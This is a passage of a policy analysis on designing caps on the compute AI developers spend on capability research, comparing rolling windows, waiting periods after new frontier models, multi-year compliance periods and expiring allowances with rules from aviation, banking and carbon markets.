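A stricter short limit brings the large run closer to the intended 533 days but gives developers less flexibility. With a limit of 20% in any 14 days, the run takes 491 days, and with 50% it takes 411. Under the nested limits, a developer could still put 55 fleet-days into a nine-month run, compared with 41 at a steady rate. Shortening the long window from a year to nine months would reduce the 55 to 41, but the 80 fleet-day run would then finish in 401 days instead of 449, because 80 is just under two nine-month allowances. No single window length is best for every size of run, so a designer should test a proposed pair of windows on several sizes.

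Airline pilots in the United States work under nested limits of this kind. eCFR's *Cumulative limitations*, a section of the federal regulations, limits a pilot to 100 hours of flight time in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days) and 1,000 hours in any 365 consecutive days. Thirteen 28-day windows at 100 hours each would total 1,300 hours, so the short limit permits 1.3 times the long-run rate. A pilot who flew at the short limit would use up the year's hours after 280 days and then have to stop for 85. If compute limits had the same ratio, the 14-day limit would be about 19.5% and the frontier run would take about 492 days.

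The pilots' limits include all flying for any airline, so a pilot can't get round them by taking a second job. A compute rule similarly needs to count the use of rented chips. Airlines also may not schedule, and pilots may not accept, an assignment that would take the pilot over the limit. A compute regulator could likewise require developers to check, before they start a large job, that it won't take them over their limit.

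An older section of the same code, eCFR's *Flight time limitations and rest requirements*, mixes fixed and rolling periods. It limits pilots on the domestic flights it covers to 1,000 hours in a calendar year, 100 in a calendar month and 30 in any seven consecutive days. The monthly limit alone would let a pilot fly 200 hours in the four weeks around the end of a month, but the rolling seven-day limit reduces that to 120.

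Legislators who want to keep a calendar-year compute allowance, perhaps because companies already report by the year, could use the same fix. If they added a limit of 30% in any 14 days to the annual limit of 15%, the frontier run would take 266 days instead of 80. But Epoch AI doubts that a run is worthwhile only once it lasts more than about nine months, so a developer might still choose to do it. The law would have to make the annual window roll as well to prevent the run.

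### Who needs a long window, and how often it should move

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to decide how long an averaging period to allow when companies would prefer a long one. A new plant faces a stricter review before construction if it could emit more than a threshold amount. Its owner can avoid the review by accepting a permit that limits production or operating hours over a set period.

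Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, told the agency's regional offices that the period covered by a limit should be as short as possible and generally no longer than a month, because an enforcing agency would otherwise have to wait too long to establish a violation. They made an exception for plants with "substantial and unpredictable annual variation in production", such as emergency boilers. Those plants could have a limit covering up to a year, but only if it rolled forward at least monthly. They ruled out calendar-year limits under any circumstances.

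Three years later, *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit* (Rasnic, 1992) applied the test to nine kinds of plant and put the burden of proof on the owner. An emergency standby unit was the classic case for a rolling year. A printing press that gets busy before Christmas generally did not qualify, because its owner can predict the rush. The regulator could instead set higher monthly limits for the busy season and lower ones for the rest of the year.

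By this test, AI developers have a weaker case for a long window than they might expect, because they plan frontier training runs months ahead, much as a printer plans for Christmas. Chip failures and rivals' releases are harder to predict. A regulator who followed Rasnic could approve a higher fortnightly limit for the planned dates and lower limits for the rest of the year. This would still permit a surge, but the regulator would have agreed to it in advance and could stagger surges between developers. The EPA chose short periods because they made enforcement easier, so its practice is not evidence that short periods would slow AI.

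The window's length matters more than the step by which it moves, as long as the step is much shorter than the window. If a twelve-month window moves forward once a month, all the use from a given month leaves the window on the same day. A developer that did its research late in that month therefore gets the allowance back up to a month early. In the worked example, this lets it finish the frontier run in 385 days at best, instead of 390. A twelve-month window that moves only once a year is the same as a fixed one-year period.

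Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosures would let outsiders roughly check a rolling-year total by adding up the latest 26 fortnightly reports, which cover 364 days. Checking a 14-day window every day would require the underlying logs, which would have to split long jobs by day. One research job in their sample log uses 96,000 GPU-hours. If it ran for a month, an auditor with only the total could not tell how many of those hours fell in a given fortnight.

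Bank regulation shows the danger of checking developers' fleets only on certain dates to save effort. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, and a minimum ratio stops the bank from growing too large for its capital. Many European banks calculated the ratio from their balance sheets on the last day of each quarter, while US banks had to use averages of their daily assets over the quarter. Munyan (2015) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* that non-US banks, chiefly European ones, withdrew an average of about $170 billion at the end of each quarter from one large US market for repos, which are short-term loans secured on bonds or other securities. This was roughly a tenth of that market, and the banks returned soon afterwards.

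A bank that shrinks its balance sheet for one day can pass a test taken that day, but its 90-day average barely changes. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded by requiring large banks to disclose leverage ratios based on daily averages of repos and similar transactions, alongside the quarter-end figures. This was mainly a disclosure requirement, and an average can still hide a peak in the middle of a quarter. A compute allowance should therefore count every day's use and limit use over short periods as well as the average.

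### Starting the window and letting the allowance grow

On the day the law takes effect, the rolling year covers only time before the law, so the designer has to decide what use to count for that period. If the regulator treats earlier use as zero, the developer could work at full speed until the law began, then use its full 55 fleet-days at once and continue at full speed for almost two months.

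If the regulator counts actual earlier use, a developer that had put 64% of its fleet into capability research would start with 234 fleet-days in a window that allows 55. It would have to stop such research for about 280 days before the total came within the limit. A legislator might want a pause of that length, but should choose it openly instead of creating it by accident in a transitional clause.

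The EPA faced the same difficulty with new plants. Rasnic thought it reasonable for permits with a rolling year to include interim limits during the first year. In a second memo, *Limiting Potential to Emit for Koch Refining Company's Clean Fuels Project* (Rasnic, 1992), he considered a Minnesota refinery that wanted a single limit for 59 heaters over a 365-day window, rolled forward daily. The company was apparently willing to count its emissions from the year before start-up, which would make the limit enforceable from the first day. Rasnic counted this in favour of allowing the long window.

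The simplest neutral way to start a rolling window for compute is to treat every developer as if it had used exactly 15% of its fleet on each day before the law began. The developer then can't surge on the first day. As each assumed day leaves the window, the developer can use another 0.15 of a fleet-day, so its total use after t days can't exceed 0.15t fleet-days. After a year, the window contains only actual use.

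A carelessly designed allowance that grows can bring back a boundary. Suppose the fleet doubles overnight, and the regulator sets the limit at 15% of the new fleet's annual capacity. Measured in days of the old fleet's full capacity, the limit rises from 55 to 110, while the past year's use is still 55. A developer that had kept to a steady 15% could then run the doubled fleet at full speed for about 30 days before reaching the limit.

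The regulator can prevent this by adding up the allowance in the same way as the use. If F(t) is the fleet's capacity on day t, the rule becomes

u(t) + … + u(t − W + 1) ≤ c × [F(t) + … + F(t − W + 1)].

After the fleet doubles, each new day adds 0.30 old fleet-days to the limit and each day that leaves the window removes 0.15, so the limit rises gradually over a year. A steady user can therefore use 15% of the new fleet from the first day, but no more.

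The same method works when the law tightens the cap. If the rate fell from 15% to 10% and the regulator applied the new rate to the whole window at once, a developer that had always complied would be 18 fleet-days over the limit. With daily amounts, it would only have to reduce its use to 10% from that day on.

### Curing a breach

Under a fixed period, a breach ends when the period does. Under a rolling window, a developer that exceeds the limit stays over it until enough past use has left the window, and how long that takes depends on when the use happened. If two developers each overshoot by five fleet-days and then stop capability research, one that had worked at a steady 15% would be back within the limit after 33 days, while one that had used its whole allowance in a single burst would have to wait about 310 days. A fine for each day over the limit would therefore penalize the two very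 differently for the same excess, so it makes more sense to charge for each excess fleet-day.

Making a developer stop until its total is back within the limit is a weak penalty. The developer that overshot at the end of a burst would have had to stop anyway. It used five fleet-days about ten months early, and the only consequence is that it can use five fewer when the window reopens. The regulator could remove this advantage by counting each excess fleet-day twice for as long as it stays in the window.

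Long windows help when auditors find a breach late. Suppose an audit in October shows that 10 fleet-days reported as safety research in January were capability research. With a rolling one-year window, those fleet-days still count for another three months, so the developer's remaining allowance shrinks immediately. With a two-week window, they would no longer count, and only a penalty could make up for them. This is another reason to nest a short window inside a long one.

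### Waiting periods that begin with a new model

A regulator can also avoid calendar boundaries by having an event trigger the restriction. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period after a company develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. The company could not use that model to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

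Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might grow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure on AI companies to keep up with one another and satisfy investors.

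A developer can't bank waiting time. If it holds one model back for 150 days, it gets no credit towards the next model's wait. Each model has its own waiting period, even if two are finished on either side of New Year, so there is no common date for releases to bunch around.

But a waiting period does not limit compute. With a 60-day wait and no cap, the developer in the example could train its frontier model in 80 days, and the model could start helping with research on day 140. Under the nested windows, the training alone would take 449 days. The developer could also keep using its whole fleet for capability research during the 60-day wait, with help from an older model.

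Critics expect the proposed waiting period to cause only a short delay, mainly because research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In his first essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might add an extra year or two.

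Lifland's estimates are broadly similar. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if it stayed in place throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland also assumes that the longer wait would apply to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

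Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, used simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed that after six more generations of models, Anthropic could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. He assumed for the sake of argument that all progress would stop during each wait. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half as long because in their model, research continues during the waits. Häggström's deeper objection is that a company which believes it might destroy the world should accept longer delays without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

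A small equation shows what a wait does to the feedback between models and research. Suppose that capability C grows at a rate proportional to the capability of the model doing the research, and that this model is always G days old:

dC/dt = r × C(t − G).

If C grows exponentially at rate λ, then λ = r × e^(−λG). A 60-day wait would lengthen capability's doubling time from 100 days to about 136, or from 20 days to about 48. The wait therefore has the largest proportional effect when self-improvement is fastest, which supports Amodei's description of it as a "control rod" for the automation loop. But the equation exaggerates the effect because it leaves out human researchers and growth in compute.

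Neither argument makes 14 days a long wait. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait yields about 2.1 days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, which is uncertain, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. The AI Futures Project's August plan mentions restricting AI research to models at least nine months old.

Lifland thinks the shorter wait of 14 days is a non-negligible delay and a useful way to try out the technique. He is less impressed by Anthropic's other recent step, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and in Lifland's model the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

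### When the clock starts

A waiting period needs an exact starting date, and "after training" is not exact. Developers save many versions of a model (checkpoints) during training and may keep training it after they start using it. A company could also release a series of small improvements and argue that none was significant enough to require a wait.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. Before using a checkpoint, a developer would send an auditor its hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, at first 10 and possibly rising to 90. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Each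 checkpoint is compared with that model rather than with the previous checkpoint, so a developer could not avoid the rule by making many small improvements. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

This rule requires a developer to wait a fixed number of days between training a model and using it, but sets no minimum gap between one model and the next. A developer could continue training during the wait and file a new checkpoint every day. After the first wait, it would then get a slightly better research assistant each day.

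annawang considered a true gap, in which the wait would also block training of the next checkpoint, and rejected it for two reasons. Developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also go on finding better algorithms while training was on hold, and could apply them all at once when it resumed. That stock of unused ideas would work much like a bank of saved allowance, except that an auditor could not measure it.

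A minimum gap between large training runs has the same drawback, but it would stop a company from doing several runs in quick succession, each within Calero's size cap. If runs above 20 fleet-days had to start at least six months apart, for example, a developer could start at most two or three in any twelve months. The developer would then have a reason to split its training into runs of 19 fleet-days, so a regulator would have to count runs that build on one another as a single run, as Nardo's target does.

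A lag restricts which models can help with research, while a cap restricts how much compute the research can use, so each limits something the other doesn't. elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits. In the worked example, if a 60-day wait were added to the nested windows, the new model could first assist research on day 509 instead of day 449. The developer could still do capability research during those 60 days, but only within the two rolling limits.

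## Multi-year compliance periods with interim checks

Emissions regulators often choose compliance periods longer than a year. A power company can't foresee a harsh winter, or a breakdown at a nuclear plant that forces its gas plants to run harder. Over three years, good and bad years partly cancel out. If a plant's need for allowances varies by about 20% from year to year, and each year is independent of the last, the three-year average varies by 20 ÷ √3, or about 12%. Three-year periods also mean two deadlines in six years instead of six.

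AI developers' need for compute is uneven too, but a rule that accommodates a year with a frontier run also accommodates a surge.

### How much more a long period allows

A period of n years pools n annual allowances. If each of three years allows about 55 fleet-days, the developer can use 164 fleet-days at any time within the period. It can use about 328 across a boundary by leaving one period's allowance until the end and using the next period's at the start. At full speed, that is nearly eleven months of work, enough for four frontier runs in succession.

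A long period also lets the developer start the frontier run without first holding back for most of a year. It can start on the first day of the period and finish on 21 March. It then has 84 fleet-days left for the remaining 1,015 days, enough to run about 8% of its fleet.

In effect, this developer has borrowed from the second and third years. Borrowing is riskier for the regulator than saving because a developer that saves has already slowed down by the time it surges, whereas one that borrows may fail, merge with a rival or persuade the legislature to relax the limit before it has to cut back. The regulator also cannot prove a breach of the three-year total until the developer has exceeded it, which may be late in the third year. Interim checks are the usual way to address these problems.

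### RGGI's 50% check

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a carbon market for fossil-fuel power plants in eleven US states, from Maine to Virginia. Each plant needs one allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide it emits, and its owner can buy allowances at quarterly auctions or from other holders. The states assess compliance over a control period of three calendar years.

RGGI's *CO2 Budget Source Sixth Control Period Compliance* gives the timetable for the current period, January 2024 to December 2026. Plants report their emissions every quarter. By 3 March 2025, each plant had to hold allowances for half of its 2024 emissions, and the tracking system deducted them the next day. The same happened for 2025 emissions, with a deadline of 2 March 2026. By 1 March 2027, each plant must hold allowances for the rest of its emissions from the three years. The states then spend a month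 checking each plant's account before the final deduction on 2 April.

A plant that emits 100,000 tons every year therefore hands over 50,000 allowances after the first year, 50,000 after the second and 200,000 at the end. Two-thirds of the total is due at the final settlement, more than three years after the period began.

Each allowance is issued for a particular year. Under RGGI's *Model Rule* (2025), a template that the states write into their own regulations, an allowance can't count towards a period that ended before that year began. A 2025 allowance therefore couldn't be used for the interim check on 2024 emissions. It can help to cover the other half of those emissions at the final settlement, because the control period runs to the end of 2026. The interim check therefore limits a plant to borrowing from later years for only half of its emissions.

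RGGI ran its first two control periods without interim checks. The states completed their first review of the market in February 2013, and the checks began with the next control period, in January 2015. The most likely reason for adding them is the risk of default. Without a check, an owner could run a plant for three years, surrender no allowances and go bankrupt before the settlement. A 50% check reduces the number of allowances still owed if an owner goes bankrupt.

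A plant that ends the control period short of allowances must hand over three for each excess ton, and the state can add a fine. Under the same rule, a compute developer that exceeded its allowance by 25 fleet-days would owe 75, or about 16 months of allowance. That is a much heavier penalty than making the developer wait, but it still falls due after the model exists.

The states completed their third review in July 2025. According to RGGI, they lowered the cap for 2027 from 75.7 million tons to 69.8 million, added a second reserve of allowances to sell when prices are high, raised the minimum auction price and ended new awards for offset projects. They made no changes to banked allowances. The changes are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the updated template keeps both the three-year control period and the 50% check, so the 2027–2029 period should work like the current one.

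### California's 30% surrender

California also has multi-year periods, but with a weaker check. The California Code of Regulations' *Annual Compliance Obligation* sets a company's yearly surrender of allowances at 30% of the emissions it reported for the previous year. A company that emits 100,000 tons every year of a three-year period surrenders 30,000 allowances after each of the first two years and the remaining 240,000 at the end.

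California has just changed the length of its compliance periods. Under the California Air Resources Board's *Final Regulation Order*, the current period still ends in December 2026. Two two-year periods follow (2027–2028 and 2029–2030), then a three-year period (2031–2033), and later periods alternate between two and three years. The new text took effect on 1 September 2026, according to the Board's *California Cap on Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Market-Based Compliance Mechanisms Regulation* (2026). The state did not amend the section that contains the 30% rule.

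If the alternation starts with a two-year period, one compliance period will end in 2030 and another in 2045, the last year for which the regulation sets a budget. A compute regulator could also use uneven periods to make settlements coincide with planned reviews of the law. But uneven periods produce surges of different sizes. Across a boundary between a two-year and a three-year period, the developer in the example could use 110 + 164 = 274 fleet-days.

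### What a check on holdings can't do

RGGI and California check whether a company holds enough allowances to cover part of what it has emitted, but they don't check how fast it emitted it. A plant that produced its whole year's emissions in one month could pass as easily as one that ran steadily.

To see what these checks would do to a compute developer, suppose that the regulator issues 55 fleet-days each year, that developers can't trade allowances and that the developer starts the period with no bank. If the check covers a fraction f of each year's use, the developer's use in the first year can't exceed

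A ÷ f.

With RGGI's 50%, the developer could use about 110 fleet-days in the first year, or two-thirds of the three-year total, and still pass the interim check. California's 30% would raise that limit to about 183 fleet-days, more than the 164 available in the whole period, so the developer could use everything in the first year and still pass.

The frontier run passes both checks. If the developer trains from 1 January to 21 March, it uses 80 fleet-days. At the first check, nearly a year later, it needs 40 fleet-days of allowance under the 50% rule, or 24 under the 30% rule, and it holds 55.

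In general, a check on holdings limits first-year use only if f is greater than 1 ÷ n. For a three-year period the threshold is one-third, so a 50% check has some effect and a 30% check has none. For a two-year period the threshold is one-half, so RGGI's 50% check would have no effect. A legislator who copied a percentage from one market and a period length from another could easily create a check that has no effect.

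The second and third years are harder to control in this way. A developer that did no capability research in the first two years would owe nothing at either check and could then use all 164 fleet-days in the third. The table shows the most the developer could use in each year if it used as little as necessary in the others. The last row is a limit on use itself, regardless of how much allowance the developer holds.

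| Rule within a three-year period | Year 1 (fleet-days) | Year 2 (fleet-days) | Year 3 (fleet-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim check | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Allowance for 30% of each year's use | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Allowance for 50% of each year's use | 110 | 164 | 164 |
| Allowance for 100% of each year's use | 55 | 110 | 164 |
| Yearly ceiling of 1.5 times the average | 82 | 82 | 82 |

A 100% check stops all borrowing between years but still allows saving, so the three-year period becomes a series of annual periods with banking. The surge across the boundary between two three-year periods also remains large. A developer that saved throughout the first period could work at full speed for its last 164 days and continue into the next for another 110 days under a 50% check, or 55 under a 100% check.

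Even the limited effect of the 50% check depends on the assumptions about trading and banking. RGGI's template defines a plant's emissions limit for an interim year as twice the allowances it has available, so the owner can raise the limit by buying more allowances. If compute allowances were tradable, a developer could do the same by buying its rivals' unused allowance before the check.

Banked allowances also loosen the check. If the developer entered the period with one year's allowance banked, its first-year limit under a 50% check would double to 219 fleet-days, its total for all three years including the banked allowance. RGGI as a whole is close to this position. In July 2025, RGGI estimated that private holders had about 67 million more allowances than they owed, nearly as many as the 2027 cap will add. Individual plants may hold far fewer than their share, so the check can still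 constrain some of them.

Checks on holdings are more useful when allowances grow. Suppose the developer's fleet doubles every New Year. Its three annual allowances, measured in days of the original fleet, are then 55, 110 and 219, totaling 383. Without an interim check, the developer could use its entire fleet for capability research throughout the first year by drawing on allowances for chips it doesn't yet have. If those chips never arrived, it would be far over its limit, but it would already have trained its models. A 50% check would limit it to 110 fleet-days in that year, and even a 30% check would limit it to 183.

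Carbon markets rarely face this problem, because their caps shrink. California's annual budget falls from 225.6 million allowances in 2027 to 30.3 million in 2045, so a company that borrows from later years is drawing on smaller budgets. A compute cap defined as a share of a growing fleet rises over time, which makes the later years the most tempting to borrow from.

### Whether due dates change behaviour

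Economic theory gives little support to the hope that frequent settlements would encourage steadier use without requiring it. *Market design in cap and trade programs* (Holland and Moore, 2013) discusses nine prominent markets and builds a general model of two features that are easy to confuse. A permit's validity determines which emissions it can cover, while compliance timing determines when a company has to show that it has enough permits. The paper derives conditions under which compliance timing does not affect how much companies cut their emissions.

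Intuitively, the due date doesn't change what an allowance is worth. A plant that emits a ton in January uses up an allowance it could have sold or used for another ton, whether it hands the allowance over next March or in three years. Requiring earlier settlement changes the paperwork and the risk of default, but not the plant's reason to cut emissions. Changing which years' allowances can cover January's emissions is different, because it changes how many allowances the plant can draw on.

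RGGI's interim check makes plants hand over half of their allowances earlier and prevents them from covering that half with allowances from later years. Only the second effect could slow a developer down, and it amounts to the 110 fleet-day limit on the first year.

A due date may not be so harmless in an AI race. The intuition assumes that the company expects to settle its debt eventually. A developer may believe that its next model will give it a decisive lead, or that governments will have rewritten the law within three years. It then has less reason to care about a debt due in the third year than a utility that expects to run the same plant for decades. An early check would matter more to the developer, but only if the check were strict enough to bind.

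There is little evidence on timing. Holland and Moore (2008), in *When to Pollute, When to Abate*, studied RECLAIM, a market for nitrogen oxides in Los Angeles, using facility data from 1994 to 2006. RECLAIM divides facilities into two groups whose compliance years begin six months apart. It issues permits on the same two cycles, and a facility can use permits from either one. In theory, overlapping permits should matter a great deal, but overlapping compliance dates should make no difference.

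Facilities did use many permits from the opposite cycle. The theory also predicts that companies delay cutting emissions, so emissions should be higher early in a permit's life than late, the reverse of the September rush in federal budgets. Holland and Moore tested this by comparing groups of facilities over time, but the results neither contradicted the theory nor clearly supported it.

The use of opposite-cycle permits is the more practical finding for a compute regulator. If developers' compliance periods started on different dates and they could trade allowances, a developer whose allowance had run out in December could buy allowances valid until June, and the end of its own period would no longer limit its compute use.

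No published study appears to have tested whether RGGI's plants shift emissions between the years of a control period. RGGI (2024) found that 221 of 222 plants had met their obligations to obtain allowances for 2021–2023, covering 99.9% of emissions, but plants can do this with any pattern of emissions. Even good evidence of steady emissions would be a poor guide to the behavior of AI developers, because they have more choice about when to train than power plants have about when to run, which depends on customers' demand for electricity.

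### Ceilings on use

Radiation protection has a different kind of interim limit. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that a worker's dose average no more than 20 millisieverts a year over five years and not exceed 50 in any single year. The average limits long-run risk while leaving room for an unusual year, such as one with a major reactor overhaul. The yearly limit applies to the dose itself, so low doses in earlier years don't raise it and an employer can't buy a higher one.

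The two limits still allow exposure to stay above the average for several years. A worker could receive 50 millisieverts in each of two years and would then have to avoid exposure for the other three. If the five-year periods are fixed blocks, a worker could receive 50 millisieverts in each of the last two years of one block and the first two of the next, for a total of 200 in four years, compared with the 80 that the average allows.

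The same ratio would be far too loose for compute. A yearly ceiling of 2.5 times the average would let the developer use 137 fleet-days in a year, so it could do the frontier run at full speed whenever it liked. Lowering the ceiling to 1.5 times the average would still allow 82 fleet-days, which is enough for the run. A ceiling of exactly the average would work like an annual period, so the developer could still train across New Year and finish in 80 days.

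A yearly ceiling would slow the run only if it were below 40 fleet-days. Otherwise the developer could get the 80 it needs by combining two years' ceilings across the boundary. But a ceiling below 40 is also below the yearly average of 55, so the developer could never use its full three-year allowance. The problem is that a year is more than four times as long as the run.

A quarterly ceiling works better. At a steady 15%, the developer uses 13.7 fleet-days a quarter, so a ceiling of 1.5 times that amount allows 20.5. The frontier run has to draw on four quarters. It is shortest if the developer uses 41 fleet-days in the two middle quarters and the other 39 at full speed just before and after them, which takes 182.5 + 39, or about 221 days.

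The next table gives the shortest time the run could take under different quarterly ceilings, assuming a three-year allowance large enough to cover it. The last column applies the same ceiling to every three-month period, not just to calendar quarters.

| Quarterly ceiling, as a multiple of the average | Fleet-days per quarter | Shortest run, calendar quarters | Shortest run, rolling three months |
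|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 390 days | 468 days |
| 1.5 | 20.5 | 221 days | 292 days |
| 2 | 27.4 | 144 days | 208 days |
| 2.5 | 34.2 | 137 days | 194 days |
| 3 | 41.1 | 80 days | 130 days |

With a ceiling of 1.5 times the average, the choice between calendar quarters and a rolling window may determine whether the run happens. Based on Epoch AI's nine-month limit, a developer would still want a 221-day run but probably not a 292-day one. At three times the average, a ceiling on calendar quarters does not affect the run.

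Shorter spans would tighten the ceiling further, with diminishing returns. A monthly ceiling of 1.5 times the average stretches the run to about 316 days. No span, however short, can stretch it beyond 356 days (80 ÷ 0.225), because the developer may always use 22.5% of its fleet. Slowing the run further requires a lower multiple.

The ceiling still lets a developer recover from ordinary mishaps. If a hardware failure stops all capability research for a month, the developer falls 4.6 fleet-days behind. The 1.5 ceiling allows it 6.8 extra fleet-days each quarter, so it can catch up in the next quarter. If it loses a whole quarter, it needs about two more to recover. Under the stricter ceiling, set at exactly the average, it could never catch up, so the three-year period would serve no purpose.

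The simplest way to write the ceiling into law is to set it at 22.5% of the compute available in the quarter. The developer then can't raise the limit by counting chips that will arrive next year. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly disclosures would fit a 12-week ceiling slightly better than one set by calendar quarter, because 12 weeks contain exactly six reports.

A quarterly ceiling limits how intense a surge can be, but a longer compliance period lets the surge last longer. With a three-year allowance and a ceiling of 1.5 times the intended rate, the developer can run at the ceiling for two years and stop for one. If it stops in the first year of one period and the last year of the next, it can run at the ceiling for the four years in between, using 328 fleet-days when the intended rate would allow 219. If those four years included the critical window that Calero describes, an idle year before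 or after would do little to offset the surge.

A check on holdings can supplement the ceiling by limiting borrowing at the start. With the 1.5 ceiling alone, a developer that began training on the law's first day could finish the frontier run on day 292. If allowances already issued also had to cover all of each year's use, the developer could use only 55 fleet-days in the first year and could finish no earlier than day 461. At a steady 15%, it would finish on day 533. A check requiring only 50% coverage would add nothing, because it would allow 110 fleet-days in the first year, more than the 82 allowed by the ceiling.

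The 100% check loses most of this effect after the first year, because by then the developer may have saved enough allowance to cover a whole run. Only the ceiling would then prevent the developer from finishing the run in less than 221 days.

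## Allowances that expire or lose value when saved

A quarterly ceiling limits how quickly a developer can spend saved allowance, but each fleet-day saved still covers a full fleet-day of research later. A legislator can also reduce the value of the savings by making them expire or discounting them.

### How long an allowance should last

If each year's allowance lapses on 31 December, the developer in the worked example can use at most 110 fleet-days in one burst. Letting each allowance remain valid through the following year, as a legislator might do to avoid a wasteful rush in December, raises that maximum to 164 fleet-days, enough for two frontier runs. A developer that does no capability research for 22 months reaches November of the second year with two years' allowance. It uses the older 55 fleet-days by 31 December, receives a third year's allowance the next morning and keeps its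 whole fleet on research until about 19 April.

If an annual allowance A stays valid for v years after the year of issue, the largest surge is

(v + 2) × A.

Expiry still limits how many unused allowances a developer can build up. A developer that did no research for ten years would hold 548 fleet-days of allowances if they never expired, but only 110 if they lasted one extra year.

The extra year also makes the deadline much less pressing. Suppose a developer has 10 fleet-days left on 31 December. If they expire that night, the developer has a reason to use them on low-value work, just as a federal agency does with an expiring budget. If they last another year and the regulator counts the oldest allowance as used first, the developer uses them up with its first 10 fleet-days of research in January. It then loses allowance only if it uses less in the whole year than it carried over. A legislator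 who allows the extra year therefore accepts rarer but larger surges in place of frequent small rushes.

Issuing the allowance daily avoids much of this trade-off. The developer receives 0.15 fleet-days each day, and each day's amount lapses L days later. Its savings can't exceed 0.15 × L, and no large amount ever lapses at once. If it has saved as much as it can, it finishes the frontier run in

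(80 − 0.15L) ÷ 0.15 = 533 − L days,

or in 80 days if that is longer. Each extra day of validity therefore takes a day off the run. An allowance that lasts a year permits the run in 168 days, and one that lasts six months permits it in 351.

### A carbon price that fell to nothing

The first phase of the EU carbon market ran from 2005 to 2007. Companies could carry unused allowances from year to year within the phase, but not into the second phase. In April 2006 an allowance cost about €30. The price roughly halved within weeks, after the first verified emissions figures showed that governments had issued more allowances than companies needed. By late 2007 it was a few cents, while allowances for the second phase cost more than €20.

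At that price, companies had almost no reason to avoid emitting another ton in 2007. This didn't necessarily cause a surge, because power plants burn fuel to meet demand for electricity, and free allowances add little to that demand. But an AI developer with idle chips can nearly always find another experiment to run, so an allowance about to become worthless is more likely to lead to extra computing.

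The expiry date did keep the governments' mistake from loosening the second phase's limits too, because companies could not carry the surplus forward. A compute regulator could easily set its first allowances too high, since nobody has set any before, and expiry would limit how long the error lasted.

### Staggered expiry in Los Angeles

In RECLAIM, the Los Angeles market in nitrogen oxides (NOx), each credit covered one pound of emissions in one twelve-month period. According to its *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), South Coast AQMD, the regional air regulator, randomly assigned facilities to two cycles, one starting in January and the other in July. It did this to encourage an active market and to protect participants from the price swings that would follow if every credit expired at once.

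Facilities could use credits from either cycle, so a plant on the January cycle could cover its emissions from the first half of 2000 with credits that had been valid since July 1999. Wyman describes this overlap in *RECLAIM* as the only exception to a ban on banking.

The arrangement didn't prevent a severe price spike. Credits for the current year cost less than $500 a ton from 1994 to 1997, when supply far exceeded emissions. Credits for 2000 averaged $4,284 a ton in 1999 trades. In the first ten months of 2000, they averaged about $39,000 according to the regulator's covering memo, or more than $45,000 according to the attached white paper. Credits for 1999, some of which were valid until June 2000, rose from $1,827 to $15,377.

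Power companies were running old boilers without pollution controls to meet higher demand for electricity after deregulation. They received about 14% of the allocations for 2000 but bought 67% of the credits that expired that December, counting only trades with a stated price. They also bought 60% of those that expired in June. The shortage therefore affected both cycles, whereas staggering can smooth a shortage around one expiry date.

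Coy, a senior official at the regulator, later traced the crisis partly to low credit prices, which had given companies little reason to install pollution controls. Expiry probably contributed to those low prices, because a company couldn't keep a cheap credit from 1996 for use in 2000. Expiry also meant that no credits were left from the surplus years. Other causes of the crisis were the yearly fall in allocations and the long time needed to install new controls. In 2001 the regulator removed power plants from the market and required them to install controls.

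If firms had been able to bank the early surplus, the price would probably have risen less in 2000, but they could also have emitted more that year. A legislator who wants to limit surges in compute might prefer the shortage.

Staggering compute allowances reduces the surge only slightly. Suppose the regulator issues half of each developer's annual allowance in January and half in July, and each half lasts twelve months. Around New Year, a developer can use the half about to expire, the half issued the previous July and the new half. Together these provide 82 fleet-days, compared with 110 without staggering, which is still just enough to finish the frontier run in 80 days.

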